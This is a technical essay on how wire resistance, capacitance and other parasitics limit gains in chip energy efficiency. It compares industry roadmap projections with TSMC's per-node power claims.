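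In wires, as in transistors, resistance mainly adds delay, while capacitance adds delay and also increases energy use. This matters for forecasts because the resistance of the thinnest wires has increased greatly, while capacitance per millimetre has barely changed in decades.

### Delay grows with the square of length

Suppose a wire has resistance r and capacitance c per unit length, and total length L. A short piece of it, dx long and a distance x from the driving transistor, has capacitance c dx. The charge for that piece has to come through a resistance rx. Adding up the pieces gives

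delay ≈ ∫ (rx)(c dx) = ½rcL²

A wire twice as long has twice the resistance and twice the capacitance, so the delay from the wire's own resistance is four times as long. The driving transistor's resistance R adds a delay of RcL, where c is the wire's capacitance per unit length and L is its length, and this delay grows only in proportion to length.

The table assumes a copper wire in a trench 20 nanometres wide and 40 nanometres deep, with a resistance of about 91 ohms per micrometre (derived below) and a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre. It takes the transistor's resistance as 3,000 ohms, the middle of the range given earlier for a channel 0.1 micrometres wide.

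| Wire length | Delay from the transistor's resistance | Delay from the wire's resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | 6 ps | 0.9 ps |
| 100 micrometres | 60 ps | 91 ps |
| 1 millimetre | 600 ps | 9,100 ps |

In a lower-layer wire up to about 66 micrometres long, the transistor's resistance matters more than the wire's. A signal would take nine cycles of a 1-gigahertz clock to travel a millimetre of this wire, so designers put long connections in the upper layers, where wires are wider. *The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001) gives a resistance of about 20 ohms for a line one micrometre wide and one millimetre long. If its capacitance per millimetre is the same as the lower wire's, this resistance adds a delay of 2 picoseconds, less than light takes to travel a millimetre.

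### What a shrink does to a wire

Halving a wire's width and height cuts its cross-section to a quarter, which quadruples its resistance per unit length, r. If the wire's length is also halved, L² falls to a quarter and the delay stays the same while the gates get faster, as Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974. If the wire keeps its old length, its delay quadruples.

| After halving width and height | Length also halves | Length stays the same |
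|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 2 | 4 |
| Capacitance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wire delay | 1 | 4 |
| Wire delay relative to a gate twice as fast | 2 | 8 |
| Switching energy at the same voltage | 0.5 | 1 |

Manufacturers reduced this effect by shrinking the height of wires less than the width. Ho, Mai and Horowitz projected wire and gate delays from the 180-nanometre node to the 35-nanometre node. They found that the delay of a one-centimetre wire, relative to that of a gate, would roughly double each generation, whereas the simple rules give a factor of 2.9 when dimensions shrink to 0.7 of their previous size. For wires that shorten with the circuit, the relative delay grew much less. It rose fourfold over six generations in the pessimistic projection and stayed about level for most of that period in the optimistic one.

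Most wires on a chip are short, so this was fairly good news. But it depended on copper conducting roughly as well in thin wires as in thick ones. Ho, Mai and Horowitz expected the extra scattering of electrons in thin wires to raise copper's resistivity by up to about 10%, but their estimate turned out to be far too low.

### Copper below 40 nanometres

An electron in copper travels about 39 nanometres on average before a vibration of the crystal knocks it off course. Engineers call this distance the mean free path, λ. In a wire narrower than that, the electron often hits the surface first. It can also bounce off a grain boundary, where one small crystal of copper meets another. Moon, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Materials Quest for Advanced Interconnect Metallization in Integrated Circuits*, give an approximate formula for a square wire of side d:

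ρ/ρ₀ = 1 + (3λ/4d)(1 − p) + (3λ/2D) × R/(1 − R)

Here ρ is the wire's resistivity, ρ₀ is the resistivity of the bulk metal, p is the fraction of electrons that bounce off the wire's surface as if from a mirror, R is the fraction that a grain boundary reflects, and D is the grain size. For a copper wire 10 nanometres wide with 10-nanometre grains, p = 0 and R = 0.5, the three terms are about 1, 3 and 6, so the resistivity is about ten times that of bulk copper. Moon and colleagues report about the same increase for real lines of this width.

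Resistivity rises less in wider lines. In *Resistivity dominated by surface scattering in sub-50 nm Cu wires*, Graham, Alers and colleagues (2010) measured the resistance of copper lines 100 nanometres tall at different temperatures, which let them separate resistivity from cross-section. Above 40 nanometres in width, the results fitted a formula for surface scattering alone, which gives about 2.7 microohm-centimetres at 45 nanometres, compared with 1.7 for bulk copper. Below 40 nanometres, the measured values rose faster than the formula, which they attributed to rough edges that narrow the line in places. At 10 nanometres, a tenfold increase over bulk copper means about 17 microohm-centimetres.

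Studies disagree about which kind of scattering matters most. Graham and colleagues found that grain boundaries contributed little. In *Mechanisms of Scaling Effect for Emerging Nanoscale Interconnect Materials*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2022) simulated individual electrons in lines 10 to 48 nanometres wide, matched the results to measurements, and found that grain boundaries were the main cause. Grain size probably explains most of the disagreement. The grains in Graham's 35-nanometre lines averaged 100 nanometres, and putting D = 100 into the formula cuts the grain-boundary term from 6 to 0.6. A manufacturer that can grow larger grains can therefore recover part of the loss, but not the part caused by surface scattering.

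Cooling would help only a little in very narrow wires. Ho, Mai and Horowitz mention that cooling copper from room temperature to 77 kelvin cuts its resistance almost tenfold, but it does so by reducing atomic vibrations. Scattering at surfaces and grain boundaries doesn't depend on temperature, and vibrations account for only a tenth of the resistance in the 10-nanometre example.

Copper also needs a barrier, because its atoms drift into the surrounding insulator and ruin it. Manufacturers line each trench, usually with tantalum and tantalum nitride. Moon and colleagues put the minimum thickness of this lining, which hardly conducts, at 3 to 4 nanometres. In the 20-by-40-nanometre trench, a 3-nanometre lining on both sides and the bottom leaves copper only 14 nanometres wide and 37 tall, a loss of 35% of the area. The surface-scattering formula gives this copper 2.8 times the bulk resistivity.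 Together, the smaller area and higher resistivity raise the wire's resistance from 21 to 91 ohms per micrometre, not counting grain boundaries.

This problem is worse in vias, because the lining also covers the bottom of the hole and the current has to cross it. At the 250-nanometre node, a via between the two lowest layers had a resistance of about 5 ohms, according to Ho, Mai and Horowitz. The smallest vias are now 12 to 14 nanometres across. In *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials*, Islam and Hopkins (2026) use a resistivity of 269 microohm-centimetres for a 3-nanometre layer of tantalum. At that resistivity, the lining alone adds 56 ohms across the bottom of a hole 12 nanometres square. This is small compared with a transistor's few thousand ohms, but vias also carry the supply current, and any resistance in its path wastes power.

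*State of the Art and Future Perspectives in Advanced CMOS Technology*, a 2020 review, cites work in which, at a half-pitch of 12 nanometres, filling the vias under copper lines with cobalt cut via resistance by up to 42% or 52%, depending on the shape of the hole.

Making short wires shorter no longer solves the problem of wire resistance. *Buried Interconnects for Sub-5 nm SRAM Design* (2022) makes this point about on-chip memory, whose cells share long, thin wires in the lowest layers. Moon and colleagues attribute about half of the total RC delay at the 5-nanometre node to interconnect resistance. The first premise, that parasitics worsen with shrinking, is therefore clearly true of wire resistance.

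### The energy of moving a bit

Charging a wire and discharging it again takes

E = cLV²

This energy is the usual CV² for a wire of capacitance cL, where c is the capacitance per unit length and L is the length. c depends more on the shape of the wires than on their size. A wire and its neighbour form a capacitor whose plates are their facing sides, so halving both the height of the wires and the gap between them leaves c unchanged.

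A rough calculation gives the right order of magnitude. Take wires twice as tall as they are wide, gaps as wide as the wires, and layers separated by the height of a wire. The two sides contribute 4 to the ratio of plate size to gap, and the top and bottom contribute 1. With an insulator of κ = 3,

c ≈ 5 × 3 × ε₀ ≈ 1.3 pF/cm

The electric field around the corners adds to this, and wire capacitance is usually taken to be about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Ho, Mai and Horowitz projected that it would barely change over the six generations they considered, and Moon and colleagues write that it has stayed stable from node to node in recent years.

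*Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) seems to contradict this by stating that narrower gaps between wires increase parasitic capacitance. This is true if the wires stay the same height, and manufacturers have had good reason to keep them tall, since taller wires have less resistance. Insulators with a lower dielectric constant (κ) have offset the effect. Moon and colleagues list κ values of about 4 for the original silicon dioxide and about 2.4 for porous materials. The optimistic projection in 2001 had κ falling to 1.4, but materials porous enough to reach that value tend to be too weak to survive manufacturing.

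At 2 picofarads per centimetre, a one-millimetre wire has 0.2 picofarads, and at 0.7 volts it uses

0.2 pF × (0.7 V)² ≈ 0.1 pJ

per cycle of charging and discharging, on an old node or a new one. In the early 1990s, when chips ran at 5 volts, the same millimetre took 5 picojoules. Lower voltage accounts for the whole fifty-fold improvement.

Sending a bit uses less energy on average than a full cycle, because a wire that carries two identical bits in a row doesn't switch. With random data, the wire goes from 0 to 1 on one bit in four, so a bit takes about 0.025 picojoules per millimetre. A 16-bit number then takes 0.4 picojoules per millimetre, more than half of the 0.7 picojoules that the H100 uses for an entire FP16 operation at its peak. If every operation needed a new number from a millimetre away, the chip could not reach its rated efficiency.

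Moving each number less often reduces the energy used per operation. Matrix multiplication uses the same number in many products. Moving a number 10 millimetres takes 4 picojoules, so if it is then used in 100 operations, the move adds only 0.04 picojoules to each.

Without a better insulator, chips can use less energy on wires only by lowering the voltage, shortening the distance or transferring fewer bits. A new node shortens wires inside a block of circuits to 0.7 of their length, which saves the usual 30% of their energy. It doesn't shorten wires that cross the chip if the chip stays the same size, and large AI chips are already about as big as manufacturing equipment can print. Each generation therefore saves no energy on these wires. This was also true when parasitic resistance was negligible, except for savings from lower voltage.

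Mathuriya, Kotlyar and colleagues (2026), in *Solid-state transcapacitor*, start from the same formula and argue for a switch that works at a much lower voltage than a transistor. Their company, Kepler Computing, proposes one that controls a capacitance instead of a current, and projects that it could eventually cut energy use a hundredfold. They have shown the underlying effect in experiments with barium titanate but have only simulated the rest, so a forecast for the next few years shouldn't count on the device.

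### New metals and air gaps

Ruthenium conducts about a quarter as well as copper in bulk, but its resistivity rises much less in thin wires because its mean free path is only 6.7 nanometres, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026). Under the assumptions used above for copper, a 10-nanometre ruthenium wire has about 2.5 times its bulk resistivity, or roughly 18 microohm-centimetres, compared with 17 for copper. The metals are about equal at that width, but ruthenium has the advantage because it can be used without a barrier.

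Estimates of the crossover differ. Zhao and colleagues find that copper loses most of its advantage below about 20 nanometres once they include the linings. Islam and Hopkins measured films of six metals and scored each by the product of its electrical and thermal conductivities. Copper scored best above about 20 nanometres, but adding a 3-nanometre tantalum layer removed its lead in thinner films. They favour ruthenium and molybdenum. Their calculation assumes that all the current passes through both the copper and the tantalum. That is reasonable for the bottom of a via, but it understates copper's performance in a line, where the current can stay in the copper. Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?* puts the crossover at 10 nanometres and describes copper as unsurpassed for larger wires. On either estimate, the change affects only the lowest few layers.

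Chipmakers will have to build these layers differently. They make copper wires by cutting trenches in the insulator and filling them, because copper is very hard to etch. They can instead deposit ruthenium as a flat film and etch it into much taller lines. In 2022 imec found that lines six times as tall as they were wide had about 40% less resistance than lines three times as tall as they were wide, according to Semiconductor Digest and New Electronics' *semi damascene with high aspect ratio processing reduces path to line resistance*.

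imec's more recent results give a sense of how far along this is. *Two-metal-level semi-damascene interconnect with variable width bottom metal* (2025) reports ruthenium lines at a pitch of 18 nanometres with a resistance of about 240 ohms per micrometre. If each line is 9 nanometres wide, a copper line in the same space would have only 3 nanometres of copper between its linings. At ten times the bulk resistivity, it would have about 1,100 ohms per micrometre. But only 30% of the tallest ruthenium structures passed the test for leakage between lines. At a pitch of 20 nanometres more than 70% did, which is still a long way from a chip with billions of connections. I-Connect007's *Imec Demonstrates 16nm Pitch Ru Lines with Record-low Resistance* gives 656 ohms per micrometre for lines 8 nanometres wide, and 40% of those met their resistance target.

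Tall wires take more energy per bit because their larger facing sides increase the capacitance. In the simple capacitance model, raising the height-to-width ratio from three to six increases c by 86% and lowers resistance by 40%, so rc rises by about 11% and each bit takes nearly twice the energy. Leaving air between the lines avoids this. With κ = 1 at the sides and 3 above and below, c is 29% lower and rc 57% lower than for the short lines.

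Real air gaps will do less, since some solid material has to hold the structure together, but this explains why imec presents tall lines and air gaps together. SemiWiki, reporting on an imec talk, places the combination at the 1.5-nanometre node and expects copper to last down to a pitch of 21 nanometres. Among the changes to wires, only the air gap directly improves FLOP per joule. New Electronics reports that imec's air-gap wiring passed tests corresponding to more than ten years of use.

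Topological semimetals, whose surfaces conduct better than their interiors, are further off. The surface makes up a larger share of a thinner film, so resistivity can fall as the film gets thinner. Khan, Ramdas and colleagues (2024), in *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal*, deposited niobium phosphide at 400°C, a low enough temperature for a chip that already has its transistors. A film 1.5 nanometres thick had a resistivity of 34 microohm-centimetres, compared with about 100 for ordinary metals at similar thickness and about 200 for an 80-nanometre film of the same stack.

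The record film sat on 4 nanometres of niobium. The two layers together measured 51, and subtracting the niobium's contribution gives the 34. imec's ruthenium lines work out at about 12, again assuming a width of 9 nanometres, so niobium phosphide has no advantage at the widths now on roadmaps. It could become useful below about 5 nanometres if it performs as well in a wire as in a film. The search for better candidates continues, for example in *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects*, published in January 2026.

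### Repeaters

Designers have a standard way to stop delay growing with the square of length. They cut a long wire into n segments and put a small amplifying circuit, a repeater, at the start of each. If a repeater takes time t to switch, the total delay is

n × ½rc(L/n)² + nt = ½rcL²/n + nt

More segments reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at L√(2rct), which is proportional to length.

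Repeaters have capacitance, so they use energy. Ho, Mai and Horowitz calculate that in the fastest arrangement the repeaters' gates add 60% to the capacitance of the wire, which raises the energy from 0.1 picojoules per millimetre to at least 0.16. With fewer and smaller repeaters, the gates add only 20%. The signal then takes 13% longer, but total capacitance, including the repeaters' outputs, falls by 30%.

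Neither percentage depends on the wire's resistance. With higher r, the best segments are shorter and the best repeaters smaller, and the two changes cancel. So a more resistive wire needs no extra energy per millimetre if the designer accepts a slower signal. Delay is proportional to √r, so a 28% rise in resistance increases the delay by 13%. A designer could restore the old speed by switching from the lower-energy arrangement to the fastest one, but that would raise the energy by about 43% (1/0.7).

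AI chips can mostly tolerate slower signals. A wire with repeaters can accept a new bit as soon as the last one has cleared the first segment, so a longer delay doesn't reduce the number of bits it carries per second. The data arrive a little later, which hardly matters for a large matrix multiplication whose inputs are known well in advance.

### Losses in the power grid

Current reaches the transistors through a separate network of wires, the power grid. On most chips it enters at the top and passes down through every wiring layer, and at the bottom the power wires take up space that signal wires could use. The resistance of this path wastes energy as heat and lowers the voltage at the transistors by an amount that varies with the load.

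Suppose a chip's circuits need at least 0.7 volts to keep up with the clock, and the grid loses 50 millivolts at full load (an invented figure). The supply then has to provide 0.75 volts. At full load the circuits run at 0.7 volts but draw their charge from a 0.75-volt supply, so each operation takes 7% more energy than it would with a perfect grid. At light load the drop nearly vanishes and the circuits run at 0.75 volts. Each operation takes 15% more energy, since (0.75/0.7)² is 1.15. The voltage margin therefore increases energy use even when the grid itself dissipates almost nothing.

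Lower supply voltages make this harder. A chip that uses power P at voltage V draws a current of P/V, and the share of the voltage lost in a grid of resistance R is

(P/V) × R/V = PR/V²

At constant power, reducing the supply voltage to 0.7 of its old value doubles the share of that voltage lost in the supply network. Ho, Mai and Horowitz therefore expected that designers would have to halve the network's impedance every generation to keep its noise in proportion to the voltage. Adding more circuits and running them at a slower clock avoids only part of the loss.

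Halving the grid's resistance in the example would allow a supply of 0.725 volts and save 3% to 7% of the energy per operation, which is a worthwhile but one-time saving.

### Power from the back

The most direct way to lower the resistance is to separate the power wires from the signal wires. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the underside of the wafer, where they can be wide and thick. A related step is the buried power rail, a tall metal line sunk into the silicon next to the transistors, which tiny vias can connect to the back. SemiWiki's report describes both as ways to lower resistance in power delivery.

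Removing power wires from the front also saves area. Zhao and colleagues cite a saving of up to 20% for a design with buried rails at the same node. If the wires inside a block shorten in proportion to its width, a 20% saving makes them about 11% shorter and cuts the energy to drive them by the same percentage. That could be as large as the saving in the grid, though designers may use the space for more circuits instead.

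*Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article from November, reports that Intel is shipping backside power on its 18A node, while TSMC's version, A16, is still a target for 2026 and has brought in no revenue. Samsung is also betting on the technology for its nodes below 2 nanometres, according to *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm* (Fan, 2026). *Intel eyes dual-side power in 1.4nm push against TSMC* (Chen, 2026) reports that, for a later node called 14A2, Intel is evaluating a design that brings in power from both sides of the chip.

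## What roadmaps projected and what new nodes delivered

Based on the physics alone, a new node should save less energy than new nodes once did. Published figures partly show how much less. The chip industry has published its expectations in shared roadmaps since the 1990s, and TSMC announces a power saving with every major node. The roadmap figures imply that operations per joule will rise by about 5% a year, and TSMC's claims imply about 15%. Over a decade, operations per joule would grow by a factor of 1.6 at the roadmap rate and 4.2 at TSMC's.

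### Targets and forecasts

The last edition of the older roadmap, the ITRS (International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors), came out in 2015. Its successor, the IRDS, is written by volunteers under the IEEE, the professional society of electrical engineers. The team for the 2020 chapter on logic and memory had a chairman from Huawei and members from TSMC, Samsung, IBM, Micron, equipment makers and universities. These people know the technology well, but they presumably can't publish what their employers have in development.

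A roadmap's tables set targets for the industry rather than predict what it will achieve. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0 2015 Edition More Moore* (2015) lists among its main goals identifying what the industry needs to keep up historical scaling and stimulating the necessary research. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024), the newest, still describes its logic and memory figures as "requirements" over 15 years. If a table shows source and drain resistance falling by 15% at the next node, the industry needs that reduction but may not yet know how to achieve it.

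IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020) sets a target of more than 30% less energy per switching event at each node, at a given performance, with a new node every two or three years. A page later, it forecasts a reduction of about 11%. The target was already lower than the one in the 2015 ITRS, which was more than 50%.

To compare these with other figures, they have to become yearly rates. If a node saves a share s of the energy and arrives n years after the last one, operations per joule grow each year by

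(1/(1 − s))^(1/n) − 1

The 2015 target is equivalent to 26 to 41% a year and the 2020 target to 13 to 20%. The 2020 forecast covers six nodes from 2020 to 2034. The five steps between them, at 11% each, give a factor of 1.8 over 14 years, or 4% a year.

### Where the gate pitch stopped

The roadmaps have predicted gate pitch poorly. Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, reported on a white paper by engineers working on the new IRDS. They expected conventional shrinking to continue until about 2024 and then stop because there would be too little room for contacts. The gate pitch would by then be 24 nanometres, and the contact would take up about 11 of them.

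They gave the right reason, but the tightest pitch in production in 2024 was about 45 nanometres, nearly twice what they projected. The 2020 edition moved the end point to 38 nanometres, and the 2022 edition projects that the pitch will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Near-term projections also rose. Slides by Samavedam at imec had put the 2-nanometre node's pitch at 42 to 45 nanometres, but imec now gives 48.

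Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that last figure from imec's current roadmap. The roadmap also shows how chips keep getting denser while the gate pitch stays nearly fixed. Designers build logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks of transistors arranged in rows. A cell's width is a number of gate pitches, and its height depends on how many wires and how much transistor width it must hold. The last column multiplies gate pitch by cell height.

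| imec's node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Area relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 0.82 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 0.65 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 0.53 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 0.31 |

The pitch falls by 19% over the whole period and the cell height by 62%. From A7 onwards, much of the height reduction depends on stacking one transistor on top of the other.

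Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026), in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, also from imec, point out that a lower cell leaves less channel width for each transistor. The transistor then carries less current, and its parasitic capacitance per unit of width goes up. They conclude that making silicon transistors smaller no longer guarantees a significant gain in speed or energy efficiency. They also found that channels one molecule thick wouldn't let the pitch shrink further. The gate could be shorter, but forming the contacts limits the pitch to about 36 nanometres, the same as for silicon.

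### Voltage and energy per operation

Successive editions have also projected smaller reductions in voltage. The 2017 edition projected 0.55 volts for 2033, according to *A High-Performance InAs/GaSb Core-Shell Nanowire Line-Tunneling TFET* (2018). *Negative Capacitance Enables FinFET Scaling Beyond 3nm Node* (2020) uses the 2018 edition for its simulations, with 0.70 volts in 2020 and 0.65 in 2025. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (Knobloch, Smets and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent values of 0.65 volts in 2025 and 0.6 in both 2031 and 2037. Switching energy is 19% higher at 0.6 volts than at 0.55.

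The clearest account of energy in the roadmap's 2022 edition is a talk, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, by Frank and Edwards (2023) of Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Texas at Dallas. They calculate from the roadmap's data that low-level energy efficiency rises by a factor of only 2.03 between 2022 and 2037, or 4.8% a year.

If the voltage falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts over that time, the drop accounts for a factor of 1.36 in the improvement. The remaining factor of 1.49 has to come from lower capacitance, and that is about the reduction a single traditional shrink used to achieve. Five traditional shrinks would have cut capacitance nearly sixfold.

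Frank has an interest in the result because he develops reversible computing, which relies on adiabatic logic. He used the same twofold limit to argue for it in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2022). But the 2020 edition gives nearly the same yearly rate, and imec's table implies a similar one. If the capacitance of a circuit shrinks with the square root of its area, as the length of its wires does, then going from N2 to A3 cuts it by a factor of 1.8 in about 13 years. At constant voltage, that improves energy efficiency by 4.6% a year. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024) make a milder forecast in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, where they write that progress in speed and energy may slow down but won't stop soon.

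Efficiency improved much faster in the past. Frank and Edwards compare two supercomputers that each ranked first in the world, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Between the two, calculations per joule rose by 53% a year. They attribute about half of that (on a logarithmic scale) to transistors, whose minimum switching energy fell from about 1 femtojoule to 5 attojoules, a factor of 200 or 24% a year. This somewhat overstates the transistors' improvement, because 5 attojoules is the figure for a "3-nanometre" node and Frontier's graphics processors use an older 6-nanometre process. Even so, a fall from roughly 20% a year to 5% is severe.

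The US Department of Energy also has a roadmap, with a far higher target. It aims to make microelectronics 1,000 times as efficient in two decades, which means doubling efficiency every two years, or raising it 41% a year. Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024), in the draft *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, describe 55 technologies that could contribute, from transistors that switch at lower voltages to better algorithms. They state that none of these technologies could sustain that pace alone, and that the old two-year doubling ended around 2005. They also state that the roadmap is not a forecast, so the thousandfold figure is very weak evidence of what chips will do. SLAC's *EES2 Pledge Signing Ceremony Program* (2025) commits signatories to another round of roadmapping in 2025 and 2026.

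### What TSMC says its nodes save

TSMC states each node's benefit as either how much less power a design uses at the same speed or how much faster it runs at the same power. The customer gets one or the other, or some of each. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* describes a slide in which TSMC puts the power saving at about 30% for every major node.

| Node | Production | Compared with | Power saved at equal speed | Operations per joule |
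|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | N7 (2018) | about 30% | × 1.4 |
| N3E | 2024 | N5 | about 30% | × 1.4 |
| N2 | 2025 | N3E | 24–35% | × 1.3–1.5 |
| A16 | 2026 (target) | N2P | 11–13% (estimate) | × 1.1 |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | N2 | 25–30% | × 1.3–1.4 |

The N2 figure is the one quoted earlier from Semiconductor Digest. A16 is a version of N2 with backside power, and N2P is an enhanced N2. All About Industries' *TSMC Announces A14 Manufacturing Process for 2028* gives A16 a speed gain of 8 to 10% at the same voltage. By the delay formula used earlier, a designer could give up that speed to lower the voltage from 0.70 to about 0.66 volts, which would save 11 to 13% of the energy, and shorter wires would add to the saving.

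For A14, TSMC (2025) announced up to 30% less power or up to 15% more speed. These figures are the upper ends of the ranges in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*, which gives 25 to 30% less power or 10 to 15% more speed.

Four nodes at 30% each multiply to 4.2, the figure on the slide. Over the ten years from N7 to A14 that is 15% a year. The rate isn't steady, however. N5 came two years after N7, and 30% in two years is 20% a year. A14 is due three years after N2, and the same 30% is then 13% a year, or 10% at the lower end of the range. (N3E to N2 looks spectacular at one year, but only because N3E was a late revision of its generation. From N5 to N2 the rate is 15%.)

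| | Period | Kind of figure | Yearly gain in operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, ASCI Red to Frontier | 1997–2022 | estimate | 24% |
| ITRS 2015 | each node | target | 26–41% |
| IRDS 2020 | each node | target | 13–20% |
| IRDS 2020 | 2020–2034 | forecast | 4% |
| IRDS 2022 | 2022–2037 | projection | 5% |
| TSMC, N7 to A14 | 2018–2028 | company's claim | 15% |
| US Department of Energy | two decades | goal | 41% |

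The gap between 4 or 5% and 15% is partly due to the figures measuring different things. A foundry's figure holds speed constant and lets the designer turn any spare speed into lower voltage. The IRDS figure is for circuits at each node's planned voltage, with any change in speed listed separately. For the years before 2025, the 2020 edition projected a 6% speed improvement per node. Trading that for lower voltage would raise the 11% saving to about 19%, still well short of TSMC's 30%. After 2025, the same edition projected slower circuits, with the clock falling from 3.5 gigahertz to 2.9 by 2034, so there would be no spare speed to trade.

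The periods differ too. TSMC's last entry is 2028, and most of the IRDS projection lies beyond that.

The rest could be exaggeration by the foundry. TSMC compares the same design, with the same number of transistors, on the old and new process. It can choose a design that suits the new process, and the comparison leaves out memory chips, links between chips and cooling. Outsiders can rarely check the result, because hardly anyone sells an identical chip made on two successive nodes. They can measure the efficiency of finished products, but that also reflects everything else the designers changed at the same time. The 15% therefore rests on the claim of a company with an interest in a high figure, though customers can test it against their own designs before they pay, which probably limits the exaggeration.

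Even at face value, the process falls well short of the pace TSMC has projected for its industry. TNO's *Semicon Deep Dive* (2025) reports that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, suggested in 2021 that energy-efficient performance would keep doubling every two years. That is 41% a year, the same rate as the US goal. TSMC's own nodes supply about two-fifths of that growth, again measured on a logarithmic scale.

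### Memory cells

SRAM, the on-chip memory that holds numbers close to the arithmetic circuits, hardly shrank for a while. Each SRAM cell stores one bit and normally uses six transistors. The cell measures 0.021 square micrometres in both TSMC's N5 and N3E, which is a full node later.

IEEE's 2020 update attributes this to slower progress in shrinking gate pitch and fin spacing. Logic designers could compensate by removing fins from each cell and moving contacts on top of the gates. They could remove less from an SRAM cell because manufacturers had already packed it as tightly as they could.

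Reading a bit charges or discharges a wire that runs past a whole column of cells. If the cells don't shrink, the wire stays the same length, and a read at the same voltage takes about as much energy as before. Memory that doesn't shrink also keeps other wires long. Suppose, for illustration, that memory fills half of a block and the logic in the other half becomes 1.23 times as dense. The block's area then falls by 9%, and the wires across it get about 5% shorter, compared with 10% if the memory had shrunk as much as the logic.

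The stall in SRAM scaling may be easing. TSMC says A14 is 1.23 times as dense as N2 for pure logic and at least 1.2 times as dense for mixed designs. If memory didn't shrink, a mixed design could reach 1.2 only if memory took up less than about 11% of its area, which is low for a modern processor. Nanosheets seem to have helped. In any case, SRAM scaling is better evidence that layouts have run out of room than that resistance or stray capacitance is wasting energy in existing cells.

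### Absorbed by engineers, or hidden in smaller shrinks

The slowdown may show that parasitics are limiting efficiency gains. Or TSMC's engineers may be compensating for them, since each node has kept saving about 30% of energy while wires and contacts got much worse.

The roadmaps support the first explanation. IEEE's team attributes the 11% forecast to slower reductions in voltage and in capacitance, where the parasitic share keeps growing. In its circuit model for nodes beyond 10 nanometres, the largest part of the delay is typically the resistance of the wire multiplied by the capacitance of the gates at its far end. A stronger driving transistor does not reduce that term. But leakage had stalled voltage reductions long before, so even by the roadmap's account, parasitics can't explain the whole slowdown.

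N2 is a good example of the second reading. Lammers, reporting for Semiconductor Digest on a TSMC presentation, writes that the company reduced parasitic resistance and capacitance by up to 20% in the layers that link the transistors to the wiring above. He also reports that N2 does especially well below 0.6 volts, where it gains 20% in speed.

A14 allows a rougher but more general test, because TSMC has given both its density and its power saving. A 1.23-fold rise in density corresponds to multiplying every length by 0.90. If the shrink were ideal, with no growth in the share of parasitics, capacitance and switching time at a fixed voltage would both fall to 0.90 of their previous values. By the same delay formula, giving up the extra speed would allow the supply to drop from 0.70 to about 0.65 volts. Together, the lower capacitance and voltage would reduce power by 23%.

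TSMC promises that A14 will use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, so for the amount it shrinks, A14 should save at least as much energy as an ideal shrink. In the same formula, TSMC's figures of 30% less power at equal speed and 15% more speed at equal power are consistent only if capacitance falls by about a fifth. Geometry accounts for half of that reduction, and the rest has to come from better layouts, better transistors or lower parasitics.

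For a traditional shrink, which reduces every length to 0.7 times its previous value, the same calculation gives a supply of about 0.55 volts and a saving of 56%, close to the 2015 roadmap's target of more than 50%. The industry has therefore lost nearly half of the old saving per node, and almost all of that loss comes from shrinking less at each node rather than from saving less for a given shrink.

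Parasitics are one of the main reasons transistors shrink less with each node, since the gate pitch stopped shrinking when the contacts and spacers ran out of room. Gate length, lithography and cost also contributed, and the record doesn't show how much each factor mattered. It seems clear that engineers kept the resistance and capacitance of the finished transistor tolerable by shrinking the pitch less and taking longer over each node. Each node still saves close to 30%, but takes three years to arrive instead of two.

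(The A14 calculation rests on a simple formula, ignores leakage and uses a promise about a node that is still two years from production. If A14 comes in at 20%, the case for the second reading weakens a good deal.)

### Counting the same loss twice

TSMC's power figures compare complete circuits, including contacts, spacers and wires, so a 30% saving already accounts for parasitics. The IRDS forecast also accounts for them, because its circuit model includes a wire and the transistors it drives. Deducting something for parasitics from either number would count them twice.

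This accounting mistake could lower the forecast efficiency gain by a third over four nodes. The earlier simulations suggested that doubling a contact's resistance might raise energy use by up to 7% per node. If someone rounded this up to 10% and applied it to TSMC's figure, energy per operation would fall to 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 of its previous value at each node instead of 0.70. After four nodes, the forecast gain would be 2.8 times instead of 4.2.

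Deducting for parasitics is justified if they will get worse in a way that past nodes don't reflect, as the IRDS projects. If that projection is right, the saving per node will drop from around 30% to nearer 11%, and a trend fitted to TSMC's record will be too high. The next nodes will test this, particularly A10, after which imec expects the gate pitch to stay at 42 nanometres for years.

It is also fair to deduct for parts of a chip that the foundry's comparison leaves out, such as wires that cross the whole chip. If parts that gain nothing from the new node use 30% of the power (again an invented share), a 30% saving on the rest is a 21% saving overall. This deduction would apply even if every contact were perfect.

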